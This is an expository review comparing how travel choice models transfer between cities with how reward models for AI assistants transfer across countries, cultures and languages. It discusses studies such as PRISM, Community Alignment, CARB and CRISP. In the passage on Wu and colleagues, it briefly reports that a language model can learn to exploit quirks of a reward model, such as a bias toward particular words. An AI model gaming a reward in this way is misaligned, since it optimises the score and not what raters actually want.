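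Analysts can also separate noise from taste by using conditions that should affect only noise. *Exploring the importance of controlling heteroskedasticity and heterogeneity in health valuation*, a study of how Dutch respondents value health states, let the variance of choices vary with task type and position in the sequence. If coefficients shrink together late in a questionnaire, fatigue is a more plausible explanation than respondents suddenly caring less about every attribute.

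Repeated questions also help show why a group splits 73 to 27 on a pair. Each person may waver, choosing the more popular option 73% of the time, or people may be certain of their answers but disagree with each other. When researchers show them the pair again, people who waver will give the same answer about 61% of the time, while people who are certain always will. If people are certain, the minority has different tastes, and the low scale comes from pooling everyone into one model.

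### Nobody compared the new options

Suppose that in the source city every car trip costs €6 and every bus trip €2. A cost coefficient of −0.4 with a car constant of 0.5 predicts the same choices as a cost coefficient of zero with a car constant of −1.1. The two models' predictions differ only when a price changes, so no amount of data from this city can show which model is right.

Bowman, Bradley and Castiglione (2013) ran into this problem in tests with six regions of Florida and California, according to a summary in an appendix published by the National Academies. The survey recorded so few cycling and transit trips to work and school that they couldn't estimate many of the coefficients for those modes. A lack of local data can also be a reason to borrow a model from elsewhere. A region about to build its first rail line has no rail passengers to survey, however large its budget.

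A pair of equally polite responses gives a reward model no information about how much raters value politeness, because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between the two scores. The responses in preference datasets are often similar, so a model can predict the recorded choices well even if its weights on the features the responses share are almost arbitrary.

Training the assistant makes this worse, because it changes what the assistant writes. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) derives an upper bound on the error in the reward. The bound depends on the model's error on the rated responses and on an amplification factor that grows as the assistant's responses move away from the rated ones. If one kind of response grows from 1% of the rated data to half of the assistant's output, mistakes about it count fifty times as much. The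 bound assumes that the assistant never writes a response that had zero probability in the rated data.

### Covariate shift and concept shift

Machine-learning researchers divide these problems differently, into covariate shift and concept shift. *Generative Augmented Inference of LLM-generated Data for Market Research* (2026) defines covariate shift as a difference only in the distribution of the inputs, with the probability of each answer given the inputs identical in both populations. In concept shift, that probability itself changes.

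Whether a difference between populations counts as covariate shift or concept shift depends on which inputs the model includes. For example, people in two regions may have different incomes but choose by the same income-dependent rule. This is covariate shift if the model includes income. If the model omits it, the same cost leads to different choices in the two regions, which is concept shift. A lower scale, which means noisier choices, is also concept shift, even though everyone still prefers the same options.

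Researchers cannot distinguish covariate shift from concept shift when the two populations' inputs do not overlap. For example, if only the target population has a railway, nobody can tell whether the source population would have used it in the same way. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the existing measure of concept shift is ill-defined in this case, and proposes a replacement that researchers can estimate from samples.

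| Cause | Machine-learning term | Repair without the target population's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Different tastes | Concept shift | None |
| Omitted variable | Concept shift, or covariate shift once the variable is in the model | Add the variable and refit on the source data |
| Local circumstances | Concept shift, or covariate shift if someone can measure them | Only if the circumstance is known and measurable |
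| Different scale | Concept shift | None, but the ranking is still correct |
| Untested options | Covariate shift with little or no overlap | Ask the source population to compare them |

When covariate shift occurs with overlap, engineers usually reweight the source data. If 10% of the American comparisons concern farming but 30% of Indian users' prompts do, they can give each farming comparison a weight of 3 and every other comparison a weight of 0.78. This requires the Indian users' prompts but not their choices. The method fails if Indian users judge farming answers by different standards. If only the constants are wrong, a planner can also correct them without individual choices, using total shares from ticket sales and traffic counts.

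A shift between two sets of ratings data may come more from the content rated than from the raters. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) simulated shifts in DICES, a dataset of safety ratings by people of varied backgrounds. Changing the content that people rated moved the source data further from the target than changing the raters' demographics did. This comparison covers only the inputs, so it does not show which change would alter the ratings more.

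Several causes usually operate at once. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) tested reward models across public preference datasets and found that accuracy fell, but could not attribute the drop to any one factor. Prompts and responses in the dataset HelpSteer3 are much longer than those in Anthropic's helpfulness data. Several people graded each HelpSteer3 comparison, while the preferences in another dataset, UltraFeedback, come from GPT-4's scores. Transport studies have also had trouble separating causes. Talvitie and Kirshner (1978) rejected equal coefficients for Washington, Minneapolis–St. Paul and San Francisco, but suspected that the result partly reflected differences in how each region's transport network was coded and how outliers were trimmed.

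A crossed design would separate the effect of the raters from the effect of the material. If Americans and Indians judge the same pairs under the same instructions, differences in their answers must come from the raters, either from their tastes or from how they use the rating scale. If the Americans also judge pairs built from Indian users' prompts, engineers can measure how much of the original loss in performance came from the prompts and responses alone.

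## Do travel choice models transfer between cities and countries?

Two early American tests used the same list of variables but reached opposite conclusions. In one of them, Atherton and Ben-Akiva (1976) took a model of whether commuters in Washington, D.C., drove alone, shared a ride or took public transport, and applied it to New Bedford, Massachusetts, and Los Angeles. Rossi and Bhat report that the model passed tests of equal coefficients and predicted well in both cities, and that correcting it with local data barely improved its predictions.

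Talvitie and Kirshner (1978), in *Specification, Transferability and the Effect of Data Outliers*, compared models with the same variables for Washington, Minneapolis–St. Paul and San Francisco, and rejected the hypothesis that the coefficients were equal. They also compared groups within each region, such as urban and suburban commuters, and found unequal coefficients more often than equal ones. They concluded that coefficients do not transfer within regions, between regions or over time.

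Neither result is decisive. A model can pass an equality test because the sample is small, although Atherton and Ben-Akiva's model also predicted well. Talvitie and Kirshner's coefficients were unstable, and outliers could shift some of them substantially, though not by a statistically significant amount. Some of the differences between their regions may therefore reflect imprecise estimates more than different tastes.

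### Transfer within one metropolitan area

Koppelman and Wilmot's 1982 result fell between these positions. Their transferred models kept close to 80% of the local models' information even though the coefficients differed. Pas and Koppelman's 1984 paper in the Transportation Research Board's *Travel Measurement Issues* used data on 2,654 people who commuted to central Washington. It divided the region into three sectors that differed in income, household size, car ownership and travel time to the centre. All the data came from one survey, so differences in definitions or survey methods could not distort the comparison.

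They modelled how people travelled to work and how many cars their households owned. Before measuring transfer, they reset the constants to match the actual shares in each target sector. The table gives the resulting transfer indices.

| Source → target | Travel mode | Car ownership |
|---|---|---|
| Sector 1 → 2 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Sector 2 → 1 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Sector 1 → 3 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Sector 3 → 1 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
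| Sector 2 → 3 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Sector 3 → 2 | 0.95 | 0.86 |

Every transferred model achieved at least 86% of the local model's gain. These figures overstate how well simple transfer works, because Pas and Koppelman had already corrected the constants and all the commuters worked in the same downtown.

Other researchers had less success within a single region. Koppelman and Rose (1983) split Baltimore into northern and southern sectors, and transfer between them failed on every type of measure they used. Transfer worked much better when they split Washington and Minneapolis–St. Paul the same way. Watson and Westin (1975) sorted car and train trips in the Edinburgh–Glasgow area into six groups by where they began and ended. Models transferred well among the three groups with one end in a central city, but not among the other three. The models included no traveller characteristics, so differences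 in who made each kind of trip could have caused the failures.

Researchers also disagreed about how much transfer was enough. Abdelwahab (1991) divided 23 Canadian metropolitan areas into an eastern and a western region and transferred intercity travel models between the two. After updating, the transferred models provided between 50% and 93% of the local models' information. Rossi and Bhat describe this as poor transferability, but they describe Koppelman and Wilmot's 80%, which is inside that range, as "not bad".

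### Between countries

In *A Comparison of Disaggregate Mode Choice Models in Different Environments*, Ortúzar and Fernández compared commuters in a corridor outside Leeds, England, in 1975 with commuters in a wealthy part of Santiago, Chile, in 1981. Car ownership was similar in the two samples, so they hoped to attribute any differences to economy and culture. They took the variables that had worked best in Leeds and estimated new coefficients for them from the choices of 517 Santiago commuters. They never used the Leeds coefficients to predict travel in Santiago.

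| Variable | Leeds coefficient | Santiago coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | −0.052 | 0.023 |
| Time in vehicle | −0.072 | 0.004 |
| Waiting time | −0.243 | −0.372 |
| Walking time | −0.149 | 0.023 |

All four coefficients should be negative, since people dislike spending money and time. In Santiago only waiting time had the expected sign. The cost and walking coefficients were statistically indistinguishable from zero, and dozens of alternative specifications did not produce sensible values for them. When Ortúzar and Fernández separated time in the metro from time in other public transport, they got coefficients of −0.085 and −0.065, both close to the Leeds figure. But more time in a car then appeared to make driving more attractive, so they dropped car time from the model.

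They concluded that the model did not transfer even by a loose, practical standard. The failure was in the specification, so it is weak evidence about whether Chileans and Britons value time and money differently. The Leeds survey had not recorded income, so neither model included it, and cost had been insignificant in most earlier Chilean studies too. Santiago commuters also had up to nine travel options, compared with six in Leeds, and their metro ran 30 trains an hour, compared with five on the Leeds line.

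Bekhor and Prato (2009) compared the routes that university staff in Boston and Turin took to work. They found that the same technique for generating plausible routes worked best in both cities, but they could not confirm that the coefficients of any route-choice model transferred. Planners sometimes reuse models without testing whether they transfer. Rossi and Bhat mention a 2010 project that used parts of a Toronto model in London on the assumption that they would transfer.

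Most of the evidence from developing countries comes from transfers within one country. Santoso and Tsunokawa (2005) applied a model of walking, cycling and motorcycling from urban Ho Chi Minh City to its suburbs, and it improved much only when they re-estimated both the constants and the scale. Kawamoto (2003) compared regression models of the number of trips people made in two Brazilian cities, São Paulo and Bauru. According to the National Academies review, the coefficients transferred only when he measured every variable relative to its local average and spread. This suggests that owning one more car affected the number of trips differently in the two cities, but owning more cars than was typical locally had a similar effect in both.

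### Models of whole days

Newer models, called activity-based models, predict what a person does over a whole day, where and when they do it, and how they get there. Researchers hoped these models would transfer better than models of single trips, because people everywhere have to work, shop and look after children.

In the first test, Arentze and colleagues (2002) applied a model from the south of Rotterdam to two other Dutch municipalities. They found substantial evidence of transfer for everything except the choice of travel mode. Three American teams then ran tests in Florida and California using data from the 2009 National Household Travel Survey.

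Nowrouzian and Srinivasan (2012) modelled tours, which are chains of trips that start and end at home, in the regions around Jacksonville, Miami and Tampa Bay. Models of work tours and of optional tours made alone transferred better than models of joint household tours and of tours to drop off or collect someone.

Sikder and Pinjari (2013) modelled how adults without jobs divided their day between activities. They tried 14 transfers, each with and without re-estimated constants, and tests rejected equality in all 28 cases. Within Florida, models transferred better among the three large urban regions than from those regions to rural or less urban areas. Transfer between Florida and California was poor.

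Bowman, Bradley and Castiglione (2013) compared four Californian and two Floridian regions. They report in an appendix from the National Academies that, in every region, more than 80% of the coefficients they could estimate did not differ significantly from those of a model fitted to all six regions together. This is weaker evidence of similarity than it seems, because each region's own data went into the pooled model, and five of the six samples had 2,500 households or fewer, which makes real differences hard to detect. Tests of whole models, rather than individual coefficients, usually rejected equality.

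Rossi and Bhat conclude from these studies that models transfer better within a state than between states, but the evidence covers only two states. Bowman and colleagues found that the Californian regions resembled one another more than they resembled the pool of regions from both states, but suggested that including Tampa in the pool might explain this.

They concluded more firmly that sample size matters. The one region with 6,000 households yielded far more usable coefficients than the others, so they recommend borrowing a model based on a large sample from a comparable region rather than fitting one to a much smaller local sample.

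### Models that transfer in only one direction

Later studies found that models can transfer better in one direction than the other, as Koppelman and Wilmot had warned. In Pas and Koppelman's study, the model of travel mode from sector 1 achieved an index of 0.86 in sector 2, against 0.93 in the other direction. Nowrouzian and Srinivasan found that Miami's model of drop-off tours predicted the shares in Jacksonville very well, but Jacksonville's model did not predict Miami's well. For joint tours, transfer worked better from Jacksonville to Miami.

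The way error was calculated may explain part of the Florida result. Nowrouzian and Srinivasan accepted a transfer if the predicted shares were wrong by no more than 30% on average, relative to the actual shares. Suppose 10% of people in region A and 14% in region B make a certain kind of tour, and each model predicts its home region's share. The model from A is then 29% too low in B and passes, while the model from B is 40% too high in A and fails. The Florida asymmetry did not appear in Nowrouzian and Srinivasan's measure of fit to individual choices, and Rossi and Bhat suspect that re-estimating the constants would remove it.

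This cannot explain the asymmetry Pas and Koppelman found, because they had already matched the shares. The asymmetry may arise because some places provide more informative data than others. A model from a city where fares vary widely can work in a city where they hardly vary, but the reverse transfer may fail because fares in the second city are too uniform to estimate the cost coefficient precisely.

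### What made transfer more likely

Models of individuals or households transfer better than models of zone averages. Koppelman and Rose explained that zone models can fail even when individuals in both places behave identically, because people can vary around the average in different ways in each place. Suppose the car scores one point more than the bus on average in two zones. If it scores one point more for every resident of the first zone, 73% of them drive. If it scores three points more for half the residents of the second zone and one point less for the rest, 61% drive.

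Adding relevant variables also helped models transfer, as in Koppelman and Wilmot's 1986 study. Everett (2009) found that even a crude label for the type of area made models of household trips transfer considerably better.

How well a model transfers also depends on the type of choice it predicts. In Bowman and colleagues' comparison of Tampa with Jacksonville, models of how many tours people make and when they make them had few significant differences, while models of where people go had the most. Rossi and Bhat suggest that destination models may be inherently non-transferable, because people's willingness to travel depends on congestion and on how far apart shops and jobs are. But models of drop-off tours transferred worst of all in Florida, even though those tours depend mainly on how a household organises itself. The published tests of travel-mode models that Rossi and Bhat found covered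 only journeys to work.

Pas and Koppelman noticed that models transferred best into sectors where a local model fitted well. This is of little direct use to someone borrowing a model, who would have to build the local model to check its fit. They suggested that if models of a particular kind of choice have usually fitted well elsewhere, it is reasonable to expect them to transfer well too.

### Why "similar" cities are a weak guide

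Some early results supported borrowing a model from a similar city. McComb (1986) compared commuting models for Winnipeg and nine other Canadian cities, using the same survey and variables for each. He could not reject equal coefficients for Edmonton or Calgary, which resembled Winnipeg in size, social make-up and transport, but he did reject them for Toronto and Ottawa. Caldwell and Demetsky (1980) also found that models of trip numbers transferred between similar cities, but they studied only three fairly small cities in Virginia.

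McComb did not define similarity objectively, so planners elsewhere cannot apply his result to their own cities. Calling two cities similar because a model transferred between them risks circular reasoning. Later attempts to find a usable definition had little success. Everett studied 11 metropolitan areas and found that models transferred well between areas of different sizes in Ohio but not in Tennessee. The 2012 national guidebook looked for regional characteristics that would predict transfer and found none it could use. It still sorted many of the parameters by population, partly because readers were used to that.

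Similarity also cannot explain why a model transfers in only one direction, because Miami is as similar to Jacksonville as Jacksonville is to Miami.

Tampa Bay shows that an apparently suitable region can be a poor source of models. Nowrouzian and Srinivasan found that its models transferred worse than those of the other two Florida regions, and Bowman and colleagues found that its coefficients stood out from those of all five other regions, including Jacksonville. Neither team could explain its result. Tampa has many households made up entirely of older people, and its respondents reported far fewer drop-off trips, which could be a real difference or a flaw in the data. Because both teams used the 2009 national survey, an unusual Tampa sample could have produced both results. However, Sikder and Pinjari counted Tampa among the large urban regions between which their models transferred relatively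 well.

Rossi and Bhat concluded in their 2014 federal guide that research gives no basis for defining situations in which parameters are "clearly and definitively spatially transferable". They wrote that most results do not seem to apply beyond the places, trip purposes and datasets that produced them. If an agency has to borrow parameters, they recommend a good model from a similar area in the same state over national averages. They also advise the agency to tell decision-makers what it is assuming and what they risk if the assumptions are wrong.

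## Do reward models transfer between countries, cultures and languages?

Comparing preferences across populations requires information about the raters, which many preference datasets lack. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) set out to fill this gap with *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. In late 2023 they recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries through Prolific, a website for paid survey work. Each participant chatted with language models about topics they chose. Up to four of 21 models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the researchers recorded as a score from 1 to 100. Any two of these answers with different scores form a preference pair.

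PRISM covers far more countries than earlier datasets, but its participants in every country are English-speaking online workers who judged answers in English. Only the British and American samples match census figures for age, gender and ethnicity. The researchers also told the models to answer in 50 words or fewer.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) released Community Alignment, a dataset with fewer countries than PRISM but more languages. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Annotators chose the best of four responses. For 2,582 of the prompts, at least ten people judged the same set of responses, so researchers can compare raters on the same material. In PRISM, normally only one person judged each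 set.

Kirk and colleagues ranked the 21 models separately for each region. Mistral-7b ranked seven places higher among African participants than overall, Llama-7b seven places lower among Asian participants, and PaLM 2 four places lower among Americans. Some of this is probably chance, because rankings also varied a lot between random samples of 100 participants. Topics also differed by region, with Americans asking about abortion the most, and a model's rank depended on the topic.

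They also ran a simple transfer test within the United States, in which one group picked the language model that everyone would get. A model chosen by 100 men tended to suit the population less well than one chosen by 100 people from the representative sample. A model chosen by 100 white participants tended to suit the population slightly better on average than the representative sample's choice, but suited non-white participants less well.

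### A borrowed reward model in seven countries

*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* comes closest to a transport researcher's test of simple transfer. Minsik Oh and colleagues took a reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project, and tested it on PRISM participants from seven countries. They then fine-tuned it for each country by training it further on pairs from other participants there. They left out the United States and Britain because they considered opinions there to be the majority view.

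The unadapted model ranked 58.6% of pairs correctly on average, and the fine-tuned models 62.1%. Oh and colleagues report only the accuracies; the transfer index and the numbers of test pairs in the table are calculated here from their figures. The index is the accuracy version, with a coin flip as the reference and the fine-tuned model as the local model.

| Country | Test pairs (inferred) | Unadapted model | Fine-tuned model | Transfer index |
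|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 122 | 51.6% | 60.9% | 0.15 |
| Chile | 462 | 54.5% | 60.0% | 0.45 |
| New Zealand | 359 | 56.6% | 62.6% | 0.52 |
| Canada | 346 | 60.4% | 63.6% | 0.77 |
| Israel | 284 | 63.0% | 66.0% | 0.82 |
| Australia | 411 | 59.6% | 59.9% | 0.97 |
| South Africa | 281 | 64.1% | 61.8% | 1.19 |

The samples are too small to rank the countries by how well the borrowed model transferred. In these samples, it kept nearly all of the local model's advantage in Australia and hardly any in Mexico, while in South Africa local training made the model worse. Averaged over three training runs, fine-tuning corrected about 20 of the 59 Mexican pairs that the unadapted model had got wrong and introduced errors in 9 of the 63 that it had got right. The South African index is above 1 because of a net difference of six pairs.

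The 122 pairs could come from just three or four Mexicans, since PRISM participants typically held six conversations and an opening turn with four rated answers yields six pairs. The error margins that Oh and colleagues report, about 1.5 points for the fine-tuned Mexican model, come from repeating the training with the data in a different order. They don't include the uncertainty from testing so few people.

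The results also depend heavily on which reward model is borrowed. Oh and colleagues repeated the experiment with Tülu 3, a newer and larger model. It averaged 62.55% without adaptation and 62.86% after fine-tuning, which gives an index of 0.98. In Chile it scored 63.6% both before and after, so the Chilean index rose from 0.45 with the OpenAssistant model to 1.00 with Tülu 3, even though the participants were the same. The OpenAssistant model's low index therefore came from its being a weaker model, which Chilean data partly made up for, and not from unusual Chilean tastes.

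The results for Mexico are harder to explain. Both reward models scored 51.6% there before adaptation, but fine-tuning raised the OpenAssistant model to 60.9% and Tülu 3 to only 52.2%. Either the smaller OpenAssistant model learned something about Mexican raters that Tülu 3 did not, or its gain was due to chance.

Another problem with treating the fine-tuning gain as a measure of national taste is that a model fine-tuned on Chilean pairs also learns to judge the kind of answers in PRISM, which are very short and often on controversial subjects. Fine-tuning on Canadian pairs and testing on Chileans could separate the two effects. If accuracy rose as much as with Chilean pairs, the gain would have little to do with Chile. None of the methods that Oh and colleagues compare makes this comparison. The 64% accuracy on PRISM reported in *PEBS* is at least compatible with the gain coming from learning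 to judge PRISM's answers, since that reward model learned from participants of all countries together, although it was a different model with different test participants.

### Filtering and weighting the local pairs

Oh and colleagues mainly aimed to make better use of a small number of local comparisons. They reasoned that a borrowed model learns nothing new from most of these comparisons because it already predicts the rater's choice. Their method first selects the local comparisons where the borrowed model gives the rater's choice a probability below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, it keeps only those where the model favors the response the rater rejected.

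It then gives each remaining pair a weight in training:

$$W = \min\left(e^{(r_{+} - r_{-})/\beta},\ 1\right)$$

Here *r*₊ is the borrowed model's score for the response the rater chose, *r*₋ is its score for the rejected response, and β controls how sharply the weight falls. With β set to 1, a pair gets a weight of 0.37 if the borrowed model scored the rejected response one point higher, and 0.05 if the gap is three points.

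The weights are based on the assumption that large disagreements are more often errors or extreme views, while small ones are more often cultural differences. Some examples in the paper support this, such as an answer about slicing cheesecake that trails off into computer code. But another response on the list of extremes describes New Zealand's National party as "a party for white middle aged men and women", and a rater could sincerely have liked that answer. If a country differs sharply from the rest of the world on some subject, the method gives the least weight to the evidence of that difference.

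Filtering without weighting reduced accuracy to 46.9%, below chance, because the model saw only pairs it had got wrong and learned to reverse its judgments. Filtering and weighting together gave 62.7%, or 63.4% with tuned settings, compared with 62.1% for ordinary fine-tuning on all the pairs. Choosing pairs by disagreement helped. In one comparison, the tuned method reached 63.7%, while weighted training on a random subset of the same size reached 60.3%. However, the tuned settings seem to come from trials on the same test pairs, which would make the tuned results optimistic.

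With Tülu 3, the unadapted model averaged 62.55%. Weighting alone raised the average to 63.0%, but filtering and weighting together lowered it to 61.4%. A developer with a strong reward model would have gained at most half a percentage point from these methods.

Oh and colleagues also tested the adapted OpenAssistant models on GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions with the percentage of people in each country who chose each answer. The similarity between the models' scores and those percentages rose from about 83 to 92 out of 100 for Chile, Mexico and Canada, and fell slightly for Australia. All four are countries where the method had already done best on PRISM, so the test provides little evidence about other countries.

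### The choice of reward model matters more than the group

In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) found a similar dependence on the source model when comparing reward models with opinion surveys. Elle gave seven open reward models the questions in OpinionQA, which come from American opinion polls, along with material from PRISM. Each model scored every possible answer. Elle converted the scores to percentages with the logit formula and measured how closely they matched the percentages of people who gave each answer, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

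On PRISM, the models' match with all respondents together ranged from 0.732 to 0.930. The match varied more between models than between the demographic groups Elle compared them with.

Part of this spread may come from differences in the scale of the models' scores, since the logit formula turns large score differences into lopsided percentages. Suppose 60% of people answer "yes" to a question. A model that scores "yes" three points higher than "no" predicts 95% and is 35 points off. A model that scores "no" 0.2 points higher predicts 45% "yes" and is only 15 points off, even though it ranks the less popular answer first. A reward model can therefore match opinions well mainly because it gives the answers similar scores, and such a model would not help train an assistant.

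The seven models were much more alike in which groups they matched best. The average rank correlation between models was 0.67 across all groups (1 would mean identical rankings), with 0.91 for income groups and 0.83 for political parties, but only 0.05 for citizenship. The models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education. Elle interprets the similarity as a shared social bias. If so, a developer could not avoid it by switching models. But some of the similarity may arise because a group whose members disagree more among themselves will look closer to any model that spreads its percentages evenly.

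Elle also prompted the reward models to represent particular groups, using a short biography, an instruction to answer as a member of the group, or a question and answer about the person's background. Most models matched the groups better without these prompts. Most of the data dates from the third quarter of 2024, so newer reward models may respond better.

### Tastes that the responses never test

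Countries are also a crude way of grouping people by taste. Zhang, Milli and colleagues had the polling company YouGov survey nationally representative samples in the five Community Alignment countries, 15,000 people in all. Participants read everyday chatbot requests, such as for travel tips or writing help, and picked one of four responses in their own language. One was an ordinary answer from the language model Llama 3.3. The researchers selected the other three to differ in values, with one at each end of a value dimension and one balanced between them.

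The main analysis used two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from survival (economic and physical security) to self-expression. In all five countries, most people's choices averaged out near the middle, but substantial numbers of people fell into each of the four combinations of values. Even a reward model that learned a country's average perfectly would mispredict the preferences of many people there, which is a reason to model individual differences as well as national ones.

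The language models varied much less. Zhang, Milli and colleagues gave the same requests to 21 models, and nearly all of the models' English answers leaned towards secular and self-expressive values. Only 41% of participants had preferences within the models' range, meaning at least as secular as the least secular model and at least as self-expressive as the least self-expressive one. The models leaned less strongly this way in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some shifted towards traditional and survival values.

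This matters for preference data because language models write the responses that raters compare. Suppose a user asks for comfort after losing a relative. Some people would prefer an answer that mentions faith, and others a secular one. If every response is secular, the comparisons can't show how much raters value religious language, no matter how many raters or countries are included.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that, on average, 15% of sets of four ordinary responses included at least one that expressed traditional values, and 30% included at least one that expressed survival values. When they asked one model to write four responses "that represent diverse values", the figures rose to 60% and 53%.

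They then tested whether models could learn these tastes through training on PRISM's prompts. OpenAI's GPT-4o, not PRISM's participants, chose the response in each set that better expressed a given value, so the experiment shows what models can learn from the responses and not what the participants want. Assistants fine-tuned on ordinary responses, including PRISM's originals from 21 models, expressed the target value barely more often than before. Those fine-tuned on the deliberately varied responses expressed it better than their original versions in about 70% to 90% of comparisons. GPT-4o also judged those comparisons, but it did so for both kinds of data.

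A transfer test can't detect a difference in preferences that no pair in the dataset tests. Suppose Indian and American raters differ in how much they like religious language, but no pair contrasts a religious response with a secular one. The Indian local model can't learn the difference, so it predicts the Indian test pairs no better than the American model does, and the transfer index is close to 1. An assistant trained against the American model could still disappoint Indian users who ask it about a bereavement. Tülu 3's index of 0.98 on PRISM therefore doesn't rule out differences that PRISM's pairs don't test.

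### Transfer between languages

Reward models trained in one language often work well in another. In *Reuse Your Rewards*, Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model on human ratings in one language and used it to improve a language model's output in another. They tested this on summaries in six languages, including German and Vietnamese, and on chats in English, Spanish and Russian. For some language pairs, human judges who were native or advanced speakers preferred the improved output to the original in at least 70% of cases.

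A reward model trained in another language sometimes worked better than one trained in the target language. Wu and colleagues suggest that a local reward model picks up quirks in its training data, such as a bias toward particular words, and that the language model learns to exploit them. A model writing in Spanish has little chance to exploit a bias toward certain English words. Their supporting evidence is slight, since word counts alone explained 65% of the variation in reward scores when reward models scored text in their training language and 63% when they scored text in another.

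In *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained small reward models on 86,000 English comparisons, and others on machine translations of the same comparisons into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese. On translated versions of the benchmark RewardBench, the English-trained models beat the models trained in the language being tested by 2.6 to 6.0 percentage points on average, but results varied widely by task. In Chinese, the English-trained models did 17 to 27 points better on reasoning and 11 to 14 points worse on chat.

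The reward models trained on English data beat the ones trained in the target language, but both learned from the same judgments. The target-language training data was a machine translation of the English data, with some errors introduced by the translation, and the test labels also came from the English data. No Korean's opinion entered the Korean model or its test. The experiment is good evidence that a reward model can apply the same standard in several languages, but it didn't test whether Koreans share that standard.

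Wu and colleagues' study is better in this respect because people rated the original texts in each language. But people in Turkey and Germany would probably agree on whether a summary is clear and faithful to its source. Wu and colleagues assume that a good English answer is still good when translated into Spanish, and they concede in a footnote that judgments may differ more where culture matters.

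Tasks with checkable answers don't depend on taste, so they show how far language alone limits transfer. In *GRPO Beyond English*, Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026) trained nine language models on puzzles in 11 languages, rewarding them mainly for correct answers. Training in French raised accuracy on French puzzles by 25.6 percentage points, and training in Spanish raised it by 24.6. Other languages helped less with Swahili puzzles, where training in Swahili added 32.2 points, training in Telugu (the next best) added 20.5, and training in English added 17.3.

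Even when the standard of correctness was the same in every language, training in English improved performance in Swahili only 54% as much as training in Swahili did. Dobler and colleagues also found that training in some languages badly damaged certain models' abilities in others. A reward model that fails to predict Swahili speakers' preferences may therefore just be poor at Swahili, and researchers would need to rule that out before attributing the failure to a difference in values.

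### Benchmarks of cultural awareness

A common multilingual test of reward models is M-RewardBench, a translation of RewardBench into more than 20 languages. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) describes the translations as professional and checked by people, whereas Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, describe them as machine-made. Either way, the translations keep the English benchmark's labels for which response is better. Newer reward models score higher on M-RewardBench. *CroCo* (2026), for example, found that one with 8 billion parameters beat the benchmark's original baselines.

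Zhang, Chen and colleagues built a benchmark called CARB to test reward models directly on culture. Its 8,576 questions cover everyday knowledge, values, safety and the meaning of idioms in ten cultures, each tied to a language. A reward model must pick the one appropriate response among four, so guessing scores 25%. The best model, a large general-purpose language model from the Qwen3 series acting as a judge, averaged 76.5%. The best ordinary reward model, which outputs a single number, scored 73.0%. Models did best on safety and worst on values, where their results also varied most between cultures.

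They then checked whether the benchmarks predict what happens in training. They trained one language model against 17 different reward models and tested the results on other cultural benchmarks. Scores on M-RewardBench explained less than 10% of the variation in those results, and scores on CARB explained more than 60%. A reward model's success on translated English comparisons thus revealed very little about how culturally aware an assistant it would produce. (GPT-4o graded most of the cultural tests, so its own idea of each culture affects this comparison.)

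In a further experiment, Zhang, Chen and colleagues edited Arabic, Chinese and Spanish responses and measured how reward models' scores changed. The better models' scores changed when an edit altered the cultural content, such as by replacing a custom with a wrong one, and mostly stayed the same when it altered the wording or language. The weaker models showed the opposite pattern. Such a model could score well on familiar material by recognising a country's name. Similarly, a travel model can fit one city because one of its constants has absorbed some local peculiarity.

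In *CRISP*, Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained two small reward models on cultural judgment. They collected 1,636 recorded norms from 19 cultures and had AI agents turn them into social situations where the norm matters but is never stated. An AI evaluator that had been given the norm rated candidate responses, and the researchers used these ratings to make training pairs for the reward models.

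Yuan and colleagues tested each reward model by having it choose the best of eight responses to a situation. The table gives the average quality of the chosen responses on their test, NormCompass, and on CultureForest, a separate benchmark with a different scoring system.

| Who chose the response | NormCompass (1 to 5) | CultureForest (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 3.60 | 56.9 |
| CRISP, 0.6 billion weights | 3.84 | 58.7 |
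| CRISP, 4 billion weights | 3.89 | 59.5 |
| QRM Gemma-2, 27 billion weights | 3.79 | 56.7 |
| INF-ORM Llama-3.1, 70 billion weights | 3.82 | 56.0 |

The NormCompass scores are biased towards CRISP, because the same kind of AI evaluator labelled its training data and graded the test. CultureForest is a fairer comparison. On that test, all seven general reward models that Yuan and colleagues tried chose slightly worse responses than random selection did. Training the language model Qwen3-4B against a general reward model of similar size lowered its CultureForest score from 56 to 24, while training it against CRISP raised the score from 56 to 58. With the larger Qwen3-8B, CRISP made no difference to the score, and the general reward model again more than halved it.

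These are the clearest failures of transfer in the literature on culture, and they occur in reward models that do very well on general benchmarks. The models failed to recognise norms that someone had written down, but people in the 19 cultures may not prefer responses that follow those norms, since people are often tired of customs they know.

### Translated judgments and local ones

The studies disagree about transfer largely because they take their judgments from different places.

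| Study or dataset | What was judged | Who decided which response was better |
|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | English data and machine translations of it | The sources of the English data |
| M-RewardBench | Translated English responses | The sources of the English data |
| Wu and colleagues | Summaries and chats in several languages | People rating texts in each language |
| CARB | AI-written responses about ten cultures | Reference material on each culture, with human checks on a sample |
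| CRISP | AI-written responses to social situations | An AI evaluator given the norm, with human checks on a sample |
| PRISM | Short English responses | Participants from many countries |
| Community Alignment | Responses in five languages | Annotators in five countries |

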